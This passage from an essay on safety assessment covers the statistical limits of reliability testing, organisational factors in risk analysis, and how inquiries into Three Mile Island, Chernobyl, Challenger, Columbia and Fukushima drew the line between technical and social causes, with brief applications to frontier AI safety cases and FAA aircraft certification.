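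Wrongly assuming independence can greatly distort the estimated chance of failure. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs. The system runs once a second and fails whenever at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Testing is unlikely to narrow this range enough, because joint failures could be rare enough to go unseen in a century of testing and still be a thousand times as common as independence implies.

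Safety engineers face the same issue with multi-legged arguments, in which two or more lines of reasoning support one claim. One leg might rest on testing and another on a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood has studied such arguments with Robin Bloomfield and David Wright, who also research software reliability. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, by Littlewood and Wright, examines the informal idea that an argument with two legs should inspire more confidence than either leg alone, just as a system with two different versions should be more reliable than either version. It models an idealised example with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which uncertain facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues built another such network for part of the assessment of nuclear computer systems in *Bayesian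 Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*.

To draw such a network, an assessor has to state what the legs share. A testing leg and a proof leg look very different, but if both depend on the same written specification, both will miss a hazard that its author forgot. The author's competence, which is a fact about a person, therefore belongs in the network with arrows to both legs. Leaving it out treats the legs as independent, just as multiplying 27.5 per cent by itself does.

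More supporting evidence can make a claim less probable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assessor is sure the team is careful but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its test software is broken and passes everything. The probability that the model has the ability is 3.7 per cent after one pass and 2.7 per cent after two, but it rises to 5.6 per cent after twenty passes on the same software. Working software would probably have raised at least one false alarm by then, so an unbroken run of passes suggests that the software is broken, and if it is, the passes are no evidence about the model's ability.

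*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined part of an argument about cyber misuse in which every claim had to be true for the conclusion to follow, and treated the claims as independent. On that assumption, ten claims at 95 per cent confidence each give only 60 per cent confidence in the whole argument. The paper suggests that several diverse sub-arguments, or legs, for the same claim might give more confidence. They would do so only to the extent that they don't share a weakness.

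### Why testing runs out

Assessors need to ask how a company develops its systems largely because testing often can't establish a given level of safety. Two papers published in 1993, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, explain why.

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of *r* failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). Testers who want to show that the true rate is below *r* need a failure-free run so long that, if the rate were *r* or higher, a run like it would have a probability of at most *a*. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to *a* and solving for *t* gives

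*t* = −ln(*a*) / *r*,

and the testers can then claim the lower rate with confidence 1 − *a*. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours and 99 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.01 and *t* is about 4.6 billion hours, or roughly 525,000 years. With a thousand copies running side by side, the test would still take more than five centuries.

The one-in-a-billion limit on the chance of catastrophic failure conditions in airliners is probably the most frequently quoted requirement, according to Littlewood and Strigini, who defend it as reasonable. In a fleet of a thousand aircraft over thirty years, it implies roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many systems that could cause one. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on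 a ten-hour flight, they would expect to wait ten billion hours, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs take longer to reach and improve the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time between failures after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. Butler and Finelli projected the trend forward for six programs from an earlier experiment. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for each program.

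Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how confident someone should be in a system that has run without failure. If she starts with no view about the failure rate, and the system has worked for *t*₀ hours, the probability that it will work for another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another thousand. For an even chance of lasting another billion, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. If she requires an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, she essentially has to believe before testing that the system will last a million.

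That belief needs a source, so assessors turn to process evidence, which concerns how a system was built and checked rather than how it behaves. Littlewood and Strigini name experience with similar software and the record of the development method as possible sources. Both are partly facts about organisations. So an assessor who accepts a very demanding safety claim after a feasible amount of testing is relying on more than the tests, even if the safety case doesn't mention it.

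Process evidence is often too weak to show that a product is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. For someone who started with no view about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next one is still one in twelve. "Success" here means that the product reached the extreme reliability required, which nobody can confirm until it has been in service for a very long time. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of resemblance. Littlewood and Strigini think that adding a good development record to a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. Their paper *Software Reliability and Dependability* lists more rigorous use of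 process evidence among the things researchers still need to achieve.

Lower reliability targets are easier to establish by testing. Littlewood and Strigini report that UK nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, about 46,000 demands without a failure would establish that rate with 99 per cent confidence, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of testing. At this level, the test result can provide most of the evidence, and the developer's record matters less.

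Automated testers can try to break an AI model's safeguards very quickly, and about 4.6 million attempts without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. But safeguard testing belongs in this easier category only if the tests resemble real use, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Attackers deliberately look for inputs that the testers didn't try, so the number of attempts matters less than who thought of them and how hard those people tried to break the system.

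### Organisational error as a number

Since organisational facts affect the probability of failure, an analyst can try to put them into the calculation. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell did this for offshore oil platforms of the jacket type, which stand on the seabed on a steel frame. A conventional probabilistic risk analysis works out how likely a system is to fail from the performance of its components and operators. Paté-Cornell (1990), in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, went back a step, to the organisational errors that make a component weaker than it should be. In outline, the calculation is

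P(failure) = sum over all error types of P(error) × P(failure | error),

where making no error counts as one of the types. An analyst can then ask what happens if a better design review catches more of the errors. Paté-Cornell estimated that improving the review would cost about a hundredth as much as getting the same gain in reliability by adding steel.

Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992), in *Management Errors and System Reliability*, traced errors through the design, construction and operation of offshore platforms. They found that loads much higher than the platform was designed for, such as an exceptional wave, contributed only about 5 per cent of the probability of failure. An analysis that considered only such loads would therefore miss most of the probability of failure, even if it described the waves and the structure correctly.

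Her work on the heat-shield tiles of the space shuttle has a different structure. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, she and Paul Fischbeck divided the orbiter's surface into zones and used four probabilities for each:

- that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is poor;
- that neighbouring tiles follow;
- that heat burns through the bare patch;
- that the burn-through destroys a critical system underneath.

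They found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk from the tiles, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest places. They recommended inspecting the bonds of those tiles and reinforcing insulation elsewhere on the shuttle that could break off and hit them. They calculated that these changes could cut the probability of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70 per cent. According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), tiles made up about 10 per cent of the shuttle's total risk, so the total would fall by about 7 per cent.

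Two of the main inputs to this model depend on how people did their jobs, although all the inputs look technical. At the time of the study, the shuttle had lost only two tiles in flight, one because of a weak bond and the other because something hit it, probably insulation from the external fuel tank. NASA managed the tank at one space centre and the tiles at another. Separate reviews of the tiles and the tank could easily have missed the connection between them, as separate reviews of the 737 might have done. Paté-Cornell and Dillon conclude that analysts need to start from the whole system to catch dependencies like this one.

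*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) later presented a more general model of system, actions and management. It links management factors to people's behaviour, and their behaviour to how well components perform. Similarly, at an AI developer, a management factor such as a fixed launch date might shorten elicitation and so raise the miss rate, which is a property of the test.

Critics object that such inputs are subjective. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* gives the example of a platform destroyed by a once-in-500-years wave. One person will call that bad luck, and another will say that the designers left too small a margin. Some decisions are plainly mistakes, but many are questionable only in hindsight. On this view, defining human error and computing its effect is "somehow arbitrary", and the resulting numbers support little more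 than the general advice to reduce error. Agreeing on a list of causes is easier. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) compiles a checklist that includes unrealistic time frames and money alongside corrosion and software, but it doesn't estimate how much each adds to the risk.

The objection has some force, because rushed teams are harder to count than cracked rivets. But probabilities for hardware can also be poorly grounded. Before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA's experts estimated, without formal analysis, that a solid rocket booster had a one in 100,000 chance of failing per flight. Early studies that used such opinions put the risk of losing the shuttle at about one in several thousand. A later study gave a median of one in 78. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* attributes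 differences of more than a thousandfold between estimates to political pressure and a lack of hard data. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA staff often distrusted Bayesian probabilities as too "subjective", although a Bayesian analysis of near misses before the accident could have indicated a much higher risk.

An assessor who leaves out a soft input still makes an assumption about it. If she declines to guess whether the team was rushed, she still needs a miss rate, and if she uses 5 per cent, she has assumed that the team was careful. Stating the guess is usually better because other people can then dispute it.

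How much a soft estimate matters depends on what it is used for. If better design review costs a hundredth as much as extra steel, the recommendation would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. An absolute claim, such as a 1.3 per cent chance of a dangerous ability, is much more sensitive to error. Even then, the decision may need only a rough input. Suppose a regulator will accept the model in the running example if the probability of the ability is below 5 per cent. By the earlier formula, the average miss rate has to be below 20 per cent, which means the chance of a rushed team has to be below one in three. The regulator doesn't need to know whether that chance is 5 or 15 per cent. If reasonable people disagree about whether it is below one in three, the regulator should ask for planted cases before accepting the claim, and should not let the developer settle the matter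 with its own estimate.

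## Histories of reactor and spacecraft accidents that redrew the line

An analyst who gives one failure rate to a valve and another to its operator has already separated the machine from the people. Some historians and sociologists argue that accident inquiries helped create this division. When investigators explain what went wrong, they sort the causes into categories, such as a faulty part, a careless operator or a weak regulator. Engineers, courts and regulators then use the same categories to judge the next system.

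If this is right, different inquiries should draw the line between technical and social in different places, partly for reasons other than new facts about the machine. A shift in the line wouldn't be enough by itself, because people also reclassify things when they learn more about them.

### Human error before and after Three Mile Island

In 1975 US regulators published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Earlier official studies had mostly examined how bad a nuclear accident could be. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013), drawing on the sociologist Arie Rip, argues that regulators turned to how likely an accident was because the severe consequences predicted in the earlier studies threatened political support for nuclear power. Rasmussen's team combined failure data for generic parts into a failure rate for a whole plant, and put the chance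 of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In this calculation, the team treated human errors much like pump failures, assigning probabilities to separate slips such as forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance. It left out sabotage, and it largely left out the possibility that operators would misunderstand the plant and turn off a working safety system. It also left out the quality of the management and the regulator.

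Critics at the time mostly attacked the statistics. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had overseen the earlier studies, thought it "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. Regulators eventually replaced the laboratory as contractor. By early 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had conceded that the study's overall risk figure was unreliable.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, at low power and without serious harm.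 An engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company hadn't sent any to Three Mile Island.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the main problems lay with people, including managers, trainers and the regulator, and not with equipment. Before the accident, technical calculations had included operators' slips but not the rest of the organisation. Afterwards, training, control-room layout and the sharing of experience between plants became normal subjects for safety reviews.

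The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more radical conclusion from the accident. As Leveson, Dulac and colleagues explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, he argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions and so little slack that small failures will occasionally combine in ways nobody can foresee. He called the result a normal accident. On this view, "operator error" describes Three Mile Island poorly, because the operators acted sensibly on a false picture of the plant. A reviewer could blame that picture on the lamp, a technical cause, or on the operators' training, an organisational one. Both explanations are accurate, but they suggest different repairs.

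But the accident also supported part of WASH-1400, which had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had worried about. After the 1979 accident, investigators recommended more analysis of this kind, and engineers began to take the study's finding seriously.

### Two reports on Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. They had planned to run the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat but began the test at 200. This type of reactor, the RBMK, could have a positive void coefficient, meaning that more steam in the core speeds up the nuclear reaction, which makes more steam. Power surged, and the reactor exploded.

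The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its safety advisory group, INSAG, to explain the Chernobyl accident. Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna in late August 1986, and INSAG wrote its report the following week. In the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), or INSAG-1, the group identified the "human element" as the root cause and described a remarkable range of errors and rule violations, which features of the reactor then amplified. The Soviet delegation had acknowledged some of the reactor's weaknesses, according to *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* (Los Angeles Times, 1986). But its summary, which the newspaper obtained before the meeting, attributed the operators' behaviour to a wish to finish the test sooner and a lost sense of danger.

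Six years later the same group revised its account. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, gave much more weight to a defect that the Soviet delegation had not mentioned in 1986. Each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, about 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore increase the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. The group thought the defect had probably contributed decisively to the accident.

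It also went back over the charges against the operators.

| Charge in INSAG-1 | Finding in INSAG-7 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, against the rules | No such rule existed at the time |
| They ran extra pumps and exceeded the approved flow | No document forbade running all eight pumps, but the excess flow did break procedures |
| They disconnected the emergency core cooling | The rules allowed it with the chief engineer's approval, which they had |
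| They disabled the automatic shutdown linked to water level in the steam drums | They had not done so, and the rules would have allowed it |
| They disabled the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | At low power, the rules required this |
| They left too few control rods in the core | They did break this rule, and it mattered more than they understood |

The last charge shows how hard it is to assign a fault to one side. The number of rods in the core affected the void coefficient, but the operators seem to have thought of that number mainly as a reserve for controlling the power. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Brooker (2019) recounts that Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, later asked how operators should have compensated for design errors they didn't know about. The advisory group accepted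 much of this defence but still condemned the staff for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power.

### How safety culture became a category

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) traces the term "safety culture" to the first Chernobyl report, which described it as a process of reinforcement to be used alongside formal procedures and "the necessary disciplinary measures". It meant roughly that everyone at a plant should stay alert to the dangers of departing from procedure, so the people who lacked it were mainly operators.

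By 1992 the group was applying the term much more widely, attributing the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the control-rod defect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The uncorrected defect was therefore both a design fault and evidence about the designers.

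The emergency cooling changed category even more clearly. In 1986 its disconnection was one of the violations used to explain the accident. In 1992 the group accepted that the staff had permission and that the disconnection didn't affect the outcome, but it still counted the length of the disconnection as a sign of poor safety culture. The group had learned more about the rules, and it now also had a category for lawful behaviour that had no effect on the accident.

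Economic factors influenced the choice of reactor. An annex to INSAG-7, by a Soviet commission, records that planners compared three designs for Chernobyl. The RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was the easiest to obtain. Nikolai Steinberg, who chaired the commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export its oil and gas, and that its factories couldn't mass-produce the pressure vessels a rival design needed. On his account, limited factory capacity helps explain why the plant had this void coefficient. The coefficient is still a physical property that a physicist could measure without knowing why planners chose the design.

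A Soviet court convicted six Chernobyl employees, who blamed the reactor's design, while other observers blamed the Soviet style of management. In *Producing Power* (2015), the historian Sonja Schmid examines how each explanation makes sense in its own terms and depends on particular ideas about dangerous machines, the people who run them and how to organise for safety, rather than choosing one as definitive. Her analysis helps explain why the disputants sorted the evidence so differently. It is less help in deciding between them, and some of their claims, such as those about whether a rule existed on the night of the accident, were either true or false.

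### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had treated the second ring as a backup for the first, but Leveson and colleagues point out that failures of the two rings were not independent, since cold weather affected both. The backup also made the people deciding on the launch more confident that the shuttle would survive the cold.

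The Rogers Commission reported to President Reagan on the Challenger accident in June 1986. It described the failed joint in a chapter on the cause of the accident and the decision to launch in a separate chapter on the contributing cause. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the advice, and a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. The manager and the Commission drew roughly the same line between engineering and management.

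In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported that she had expected to find managers breaking safety rules under pressure to launch, but found that they had mostly followed the rules. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, the engineers and managers responsible analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It happened within the technical reviews, among engineers as well as managers, so on her reading the organisational failure was part of the engineering.

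Her account also explains that the engineers lost the argument because NASA expected numbers and they couldn't quantify their worry about the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had seen soot that had blown past the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight, and he thought it was a bad sign. This was closer to a hunch than to data by the standards of a flight review. The rule about what counted as a technical argument was a convention, and it excluded evidence that turned out to be correct.

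Yet a purely technical review could have helped the engineers. The charts they discussed that evening concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Commission added the undamaged flights. O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. An outsider with the full flight record could have drawn that chart without knowing who was pressuring whom, though facts about the organisation help to explain why nobody inside it did.

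Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again with seven people aboard. During launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing and made a hole, which let in hot gas on the return. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had begun to see it as a maintenance matter. Some engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. Investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and the foam broke a large hole in the panel. Whether foam could do this had always been a technical question, and NASA could have run the same test years earlier.

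The Columbia Accident Investigation Board moved the line again by giving organisational causes, previously treated as "contributing", equal weight with the physical cause. It concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. This change reflects the influence of Vaughan, who gave evidence to the Board and then worked with its staff on the part of its report comparing Columbia with Challenger. The Board's agreement with her book is therefore not independent support for it.

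"As much as" is also hard to interpret. If the shuttle would have survived without the foam strike, and would also have survived if managers had dealt with foam after earlier flights, then the strike and the managers' inaction were both necessary, and no experiment can divide the accident between them. It is like asking whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area. An analyst can, however, compare how much particular changes would have lowered the risk, as Paté-Cornell did with better design reviews and extra steel. The Board used its weighting instead to tell NASA that replacing the foam would not be enough.

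### Fukushima and the defence of calculation

In the American cases, calling a cause organisational was a criticism of how people had handled technical evidence. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the same move could protect technical evidence. Before the accident, according to Downer, regulators presented the risk of a meltdown as something experts could calculate objectively. One much-cited figure was a severe accident once in 100,000 years for each reactor. He asks why such figures remained credible, and finds four defences in what officials, journalists and investigators wrote:

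- The calculation did not fail, because the tsunami was bigger than anything in the plant's design basis, the set of conditions its designers had agreed to plan for.
- The failure is not relevant elsewhere, because the reactors were old or Japanese regulation was unusually weak.
- The calculation was sound, but people did not comply with the rules it took for granted.
- The calculation was wrong, but experts have found the mistake and corrected it.

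The defence from compliance depends on separating technical from social evidence. An inquiry for the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and found its fundamental causes in ingrained conventions of Japanese culture. If those causes fully explain the accident, the engineers' risk estimate could still be correct, because it applied only to a plant whose staff and regulators did their jobs.

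An estimate of accident risk can be correct and still mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a meltdown is one in 100,000 a year at a plant where people follow the rules and one in 1,000 where they don't. If 5 per cent of plants are in the second group, the average chance is about one in 17,000. Someone who quotes one in 100,000 as the risk from nuclear power has assumed perfect compliance and left out the risk from non-compliance, which is there even if it is labelled "social".

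The historical record also counts against the old figures. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014) cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, while the French manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage incident per 1.6 million years for a new design. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had had three severe accidents, counting Fukushima as one. If the true rate were one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more by then would be about one in 2,000.

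Someone who accepts the relevance defence will reply that this treats Soviet, American and Japanese reactors as if they shared one failure rate. That reply is reasonable if they can say beforehand which reactors belong together, but much weaker if they exclude each reactor only after it has melted down.

Downer thinks the calculations are fundamentally unworkable for systems as complex as a nuclear plant, which goes further than this evidence. The accidents show that the published risk estimates were probably much too low, but analysts can sometimes usefully compare two designs even when both absolute figures are wrong. Downer doesn't treat the defences as simple dishonesty, and in a related paper he advises readers to temper accusations of deception with an understanding of how ambiguous complex technical claims are.

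### Disputes without an accident

An inquiry after a disaster is under pressure to find someone or something to blame, which may distort where it draws the line between the technical and the social. Two histories of missiles are useful because the disputes they describe did not begin with an accident.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how the United States came to know how accurately its nuclear missiles would land. The evidence for this seemingly technical property came partly from test flights, which ran west from California to the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, where gravity varies in slightly different ways. Critics said the tests might therefore miss a systematic error, and the missiles' defenders said their gravity models accounted for the variation. This is the problem of resemblance that Collins and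 Pinch described, and nobody could settle it by a test in realistic conditions.

MacKenzie also noticed that the people who built guidance systems knew of many reasons to doubt the figures, as did outsiders who opposed the missiles. The most confident people were between these groups, committed to the programme but not producing the evidence themselves. He called this pattern the certainty trough. He sketched it from interviews and documents rather than measuring it, but it is useful in safety cases. MacKenzie would expect the least doubt from a board of directors that relies on its own testers.

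Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments That Count* (2013) describes how warnings about software came to count as technical rather than social evidence. In the US debate over missile defence in the late 1960s, physicists could calculate how decoys or nuclear explosions would confuse a radar, and politicians treated their objections as technical. Some computer specialists warned that the software could not be trusted because nobody could test it in a real attack. They had few accepted principles to cite, so their warning sounded more like professional opinion. By 1985, when the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile-defence programme with a similar argument, software engineering had become an established field with a vocabulary for such problems. Slayton concludes that whether an argument counts as technical depends partly on whether a discipline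 exists to make it.

Her case supports the claim that the line has a history. But by 1985 engineers had also learned a good deal about software from seeing many large programs arrive late and full of faults, so the argument deserved some of its new authority.

### Whether better knowledge explains the changes

Perhaps investigators moved the line simply because they learned new facts that required it. Chernobyl partly fits this explanation. The advisory group wrote that its first report would have been different if it had known about the control rods, and it was right to revise its view when it learned about them.

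INSAG changed its mind because it learned more, but politics explains much of why that took six years. According to Steinberg, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow reviewed 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and confirmed only the one involving the rods. The same institute then prepared the Soviet delegation's account for the Vienna meeting in August. Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl, so he has an interest in clearing its operators, but the official Soviet annexes to the second report also describe knowledge of serious design faults before the meeting. In the East European Film Bulletin's *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl*, Schmid likewise says that fuller explanations circulated inside the Soviet Union while the outside world heard about human error. The people who briefed INSAG therefore already knew the facts that it learned later.

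New facts also explain shifts in blame better than they explain how causes were categorised. Nothing learned about O-rings between 1986 and 1996 required Vaughan to call the engineers' own reviews an organisational failure. She had read far more about how those reviews worked, and she was a sociologist. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes how the field's focus moved from technology to human factors and then to organisations, and how growing numbers of sociologists, anthropologists and management scholars joined it from the 1980s. These researchers found organisational causes partly because they knew how to look for them. This does not mean the causes were not there, since engineers also find real cracks partly because they know how to look for them.

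As with Gieryn's cases of boundary-work, the history of these inquiries doesn't invalidate the distinction between technical and social. Even if every inquiry had drawn the line for political reasons, there could still be a good reason to draw it somewhere.

History is more useful for deciding how to weigh technical and social evidence. According to the RBMK's design documents, its void coefficient was negative in normal operation, which was wrong for a reactor that had been running for some time. An assessor who had only those documents in 1985 should have trusted them less on learning that no strong, independent regulator had checked them. If she had also had the measurements from Ignalina, she would have known that the shutdown system was dangerous, and the quality of Soviet regulation would have been irrelevant to judging that particular defect. But the organisation whose quality was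 in doubt decided who saw those measurements.

### The trouble with famous accidents

Most of these histories begin with a disaster and look for its causes. Investigators who know the outcome will notice every ignored memo, but few people search the files of organisations where ignoring a memo did no harm. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had returned safely from all 24 of its flights, with much the same managers and the same booster joints.

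Suppose inquiries find a poor safety culture in nine out of ten organisations that have had a disaster. The strength of this evidence that culture matters depends on how often the same investigators would find a poor culture in comparable organisations that had no disaster. If they would find it in six out of ten, learning that a company has a poor culture multiplies the odds of disaster by only 1.5; if they would find it in one out of ten, by nine. Accident inquiries provide the rate for organisations that had disasters, but almost no evidence about the rate for those that didn't.

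In a Soviet study, a psychological laboratory compared the staff at Chernobyl with those at other nuclear plants, and the commission that reported the results described the Chernobyl staff as no better and no worse than the others. This makes it unlikely that unusually reckless people caused the accident. It also complicates an explanation based on Soviet safety culture, since the Soviet Union had brought 15 reactors of this type into operation and only one exploded. A weakness that all 15 shared could have made such an accident more likely everywhere, but it can't explain why it happened at Chernobyl.

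Theories based on accidents have the same weakness. Perrow classified whole industries by how complex and tightly connected they were, and argued that accidents were inevitable in the group that was high on both. Leveson and colleagues object that this group includes nuclear weapons, which have never detonated by accident, and airliners, which rarely crash. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how complex a system was partly from how often it failed. His opponents studied organisations with good records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and attributed those records to the organisations' habits. Leveson and colleagues think these researchers also misclassified their cases, because engineers had deliberately given air traffic control plenty of slack. Studying only successful organisations can't show that their habits prevented accidents unless someone also checks whether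 organisations that failed had the same habits.

MacKenzie and Slayton did not study disasters, but they too chose programmes that were already controversial, where people had most reason to argue about what counted as technical. A fairer sample would include routine projects that nobody disputed. Researchers would have to record how assessors classified and weighed the evidence before anyone knew how the project would turn out.

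## Field studies of how aircraft regulators judge engineers

Aircraft certification comes closer to that fairer sample, because most of the designs that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves never cause a scandal. The FAA has to decide whether a new airliner is safe before any passenger boards it. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that the agency mostly judges the engineers who assess the aircraft, because it can't judge the aircraft well enough itself.

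The fieldwork behind this answer is fairly limited. Downer quotes a few anonymous aviation engineers who corresponded with him between 2005 and 2009. He also quotes two interviews from the 1990s, passed on by Donald MacKenzie, with regulators working for Britain's Ministry of Defence and for the oil industry. He relies much more on official reports about the FAA, which contain figures that don't depend on what an engineer chose to tell him.

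### The bird-strike test

Jet engines sometimes swallow birds, so a manufacturer has to show that a new engine can cope. Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, describes the test, which looks simple but calls for a judgement at every step:

1. Engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand and run it up to full climbing speed. They use a carefully prepared engine, and critics doubt that it represents engines in service.
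2. They choose the birds: one of four pounds (eight for very large engines), then a volley of eight weighing a pound and a half each, then a volley of sixteen weighing three ounces each. The rules specify weight but not species, although a cormorant is denser than many birds of the same weight.
3. They aim at the engine's most vulnerable point. On most modern engines, the main worry is stress on the front edge of a fan blade. On others it may be stress at the blade's root, or a twist that makes one blade hit the next. Changing the bird's weight or speed can change which of these matters most.
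4. They fire the birds from a compressed-air cannon at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing.
5. They decide whether the engine passed. It fails if it breaks up, catches fire, throws fragments through its casing or won't shut down. With the smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its output or stops within five minutes. But an engine that seems to have failed may pass if two birds hit the same blade, which the FAA considers unrepresentative, and one that seems to have passed may fail if the birds missed the vulnerable point.

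The bird's speed is especially contentious. Critics want 250 knots, the usual limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier. The strain on a blade depends on the angle of impact and the "slice mass", the portion of the bird that the blade cuts off and absorbs, and the agency thinks 200 knots is more likely to produce the worst combination of the two. The Air Line Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption.

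Downer's claim that both sides in such arguments always end up relying on assumptions that nobody has tested or could test seems too strong for bird speed. Firing birds at both speeds into two identical engines, and measuring the stress on the blades, would largely settle the question for that engine. But it would also wreck expensive engines, and the FAA stops asking for tests partly because of their cost. The answer also might not hold for a different blade.

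Passing the test also doesn't settle how many birds an engine should survive. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas, far more than the sixteen small birds in the test volley. The test includes no volley of large birds, though geese fly in flocks, and in January 2009 a flock of geese brought an airliner down in the Hudson River. Everyone on board survived. Downer thought that no engine could withstand such a flock and remain anywhere near as efficient, and that an occasional river landing was probably acceptable. He may be right, but that is a decision about how much risk to accept.

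These disputes are mostly about technical questions with incomplete answers, and none depends on whether someone is honest. A patient expert could examine any one of them in depth. But they all concern one test of one system, and an aircraft has a great many systems. The FAA can't examine every such question in depth, so for most of them it has to decide whose judgement to accept.

### Engineers who work for both sides

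The FAA mainly accepts the judgement of designated engineering representatives, or designees. These are senior employees of the manufacturer, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, who approve tests and analyses on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer usually nominates them and pays most of the cost. The FAA chooses, trains and supervises them. Designees work on the aircraft they assess, so an engineer may approve the analysis of a system she helped design.

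Congress first authorised designees in the 1920s, and the FAA came to depend on them much more heavily as aircraft grew more complex. Kenneth Mead of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, gave the numbers for large airliners in his testimony, *Aircraft Certification* (Mead, 1993):

| | 1980 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Designees | 299 | 1,287 |
| FAA engineers and test pilots | 89 | 117 |
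| Designees per FAA employee | about 3 | 11 |

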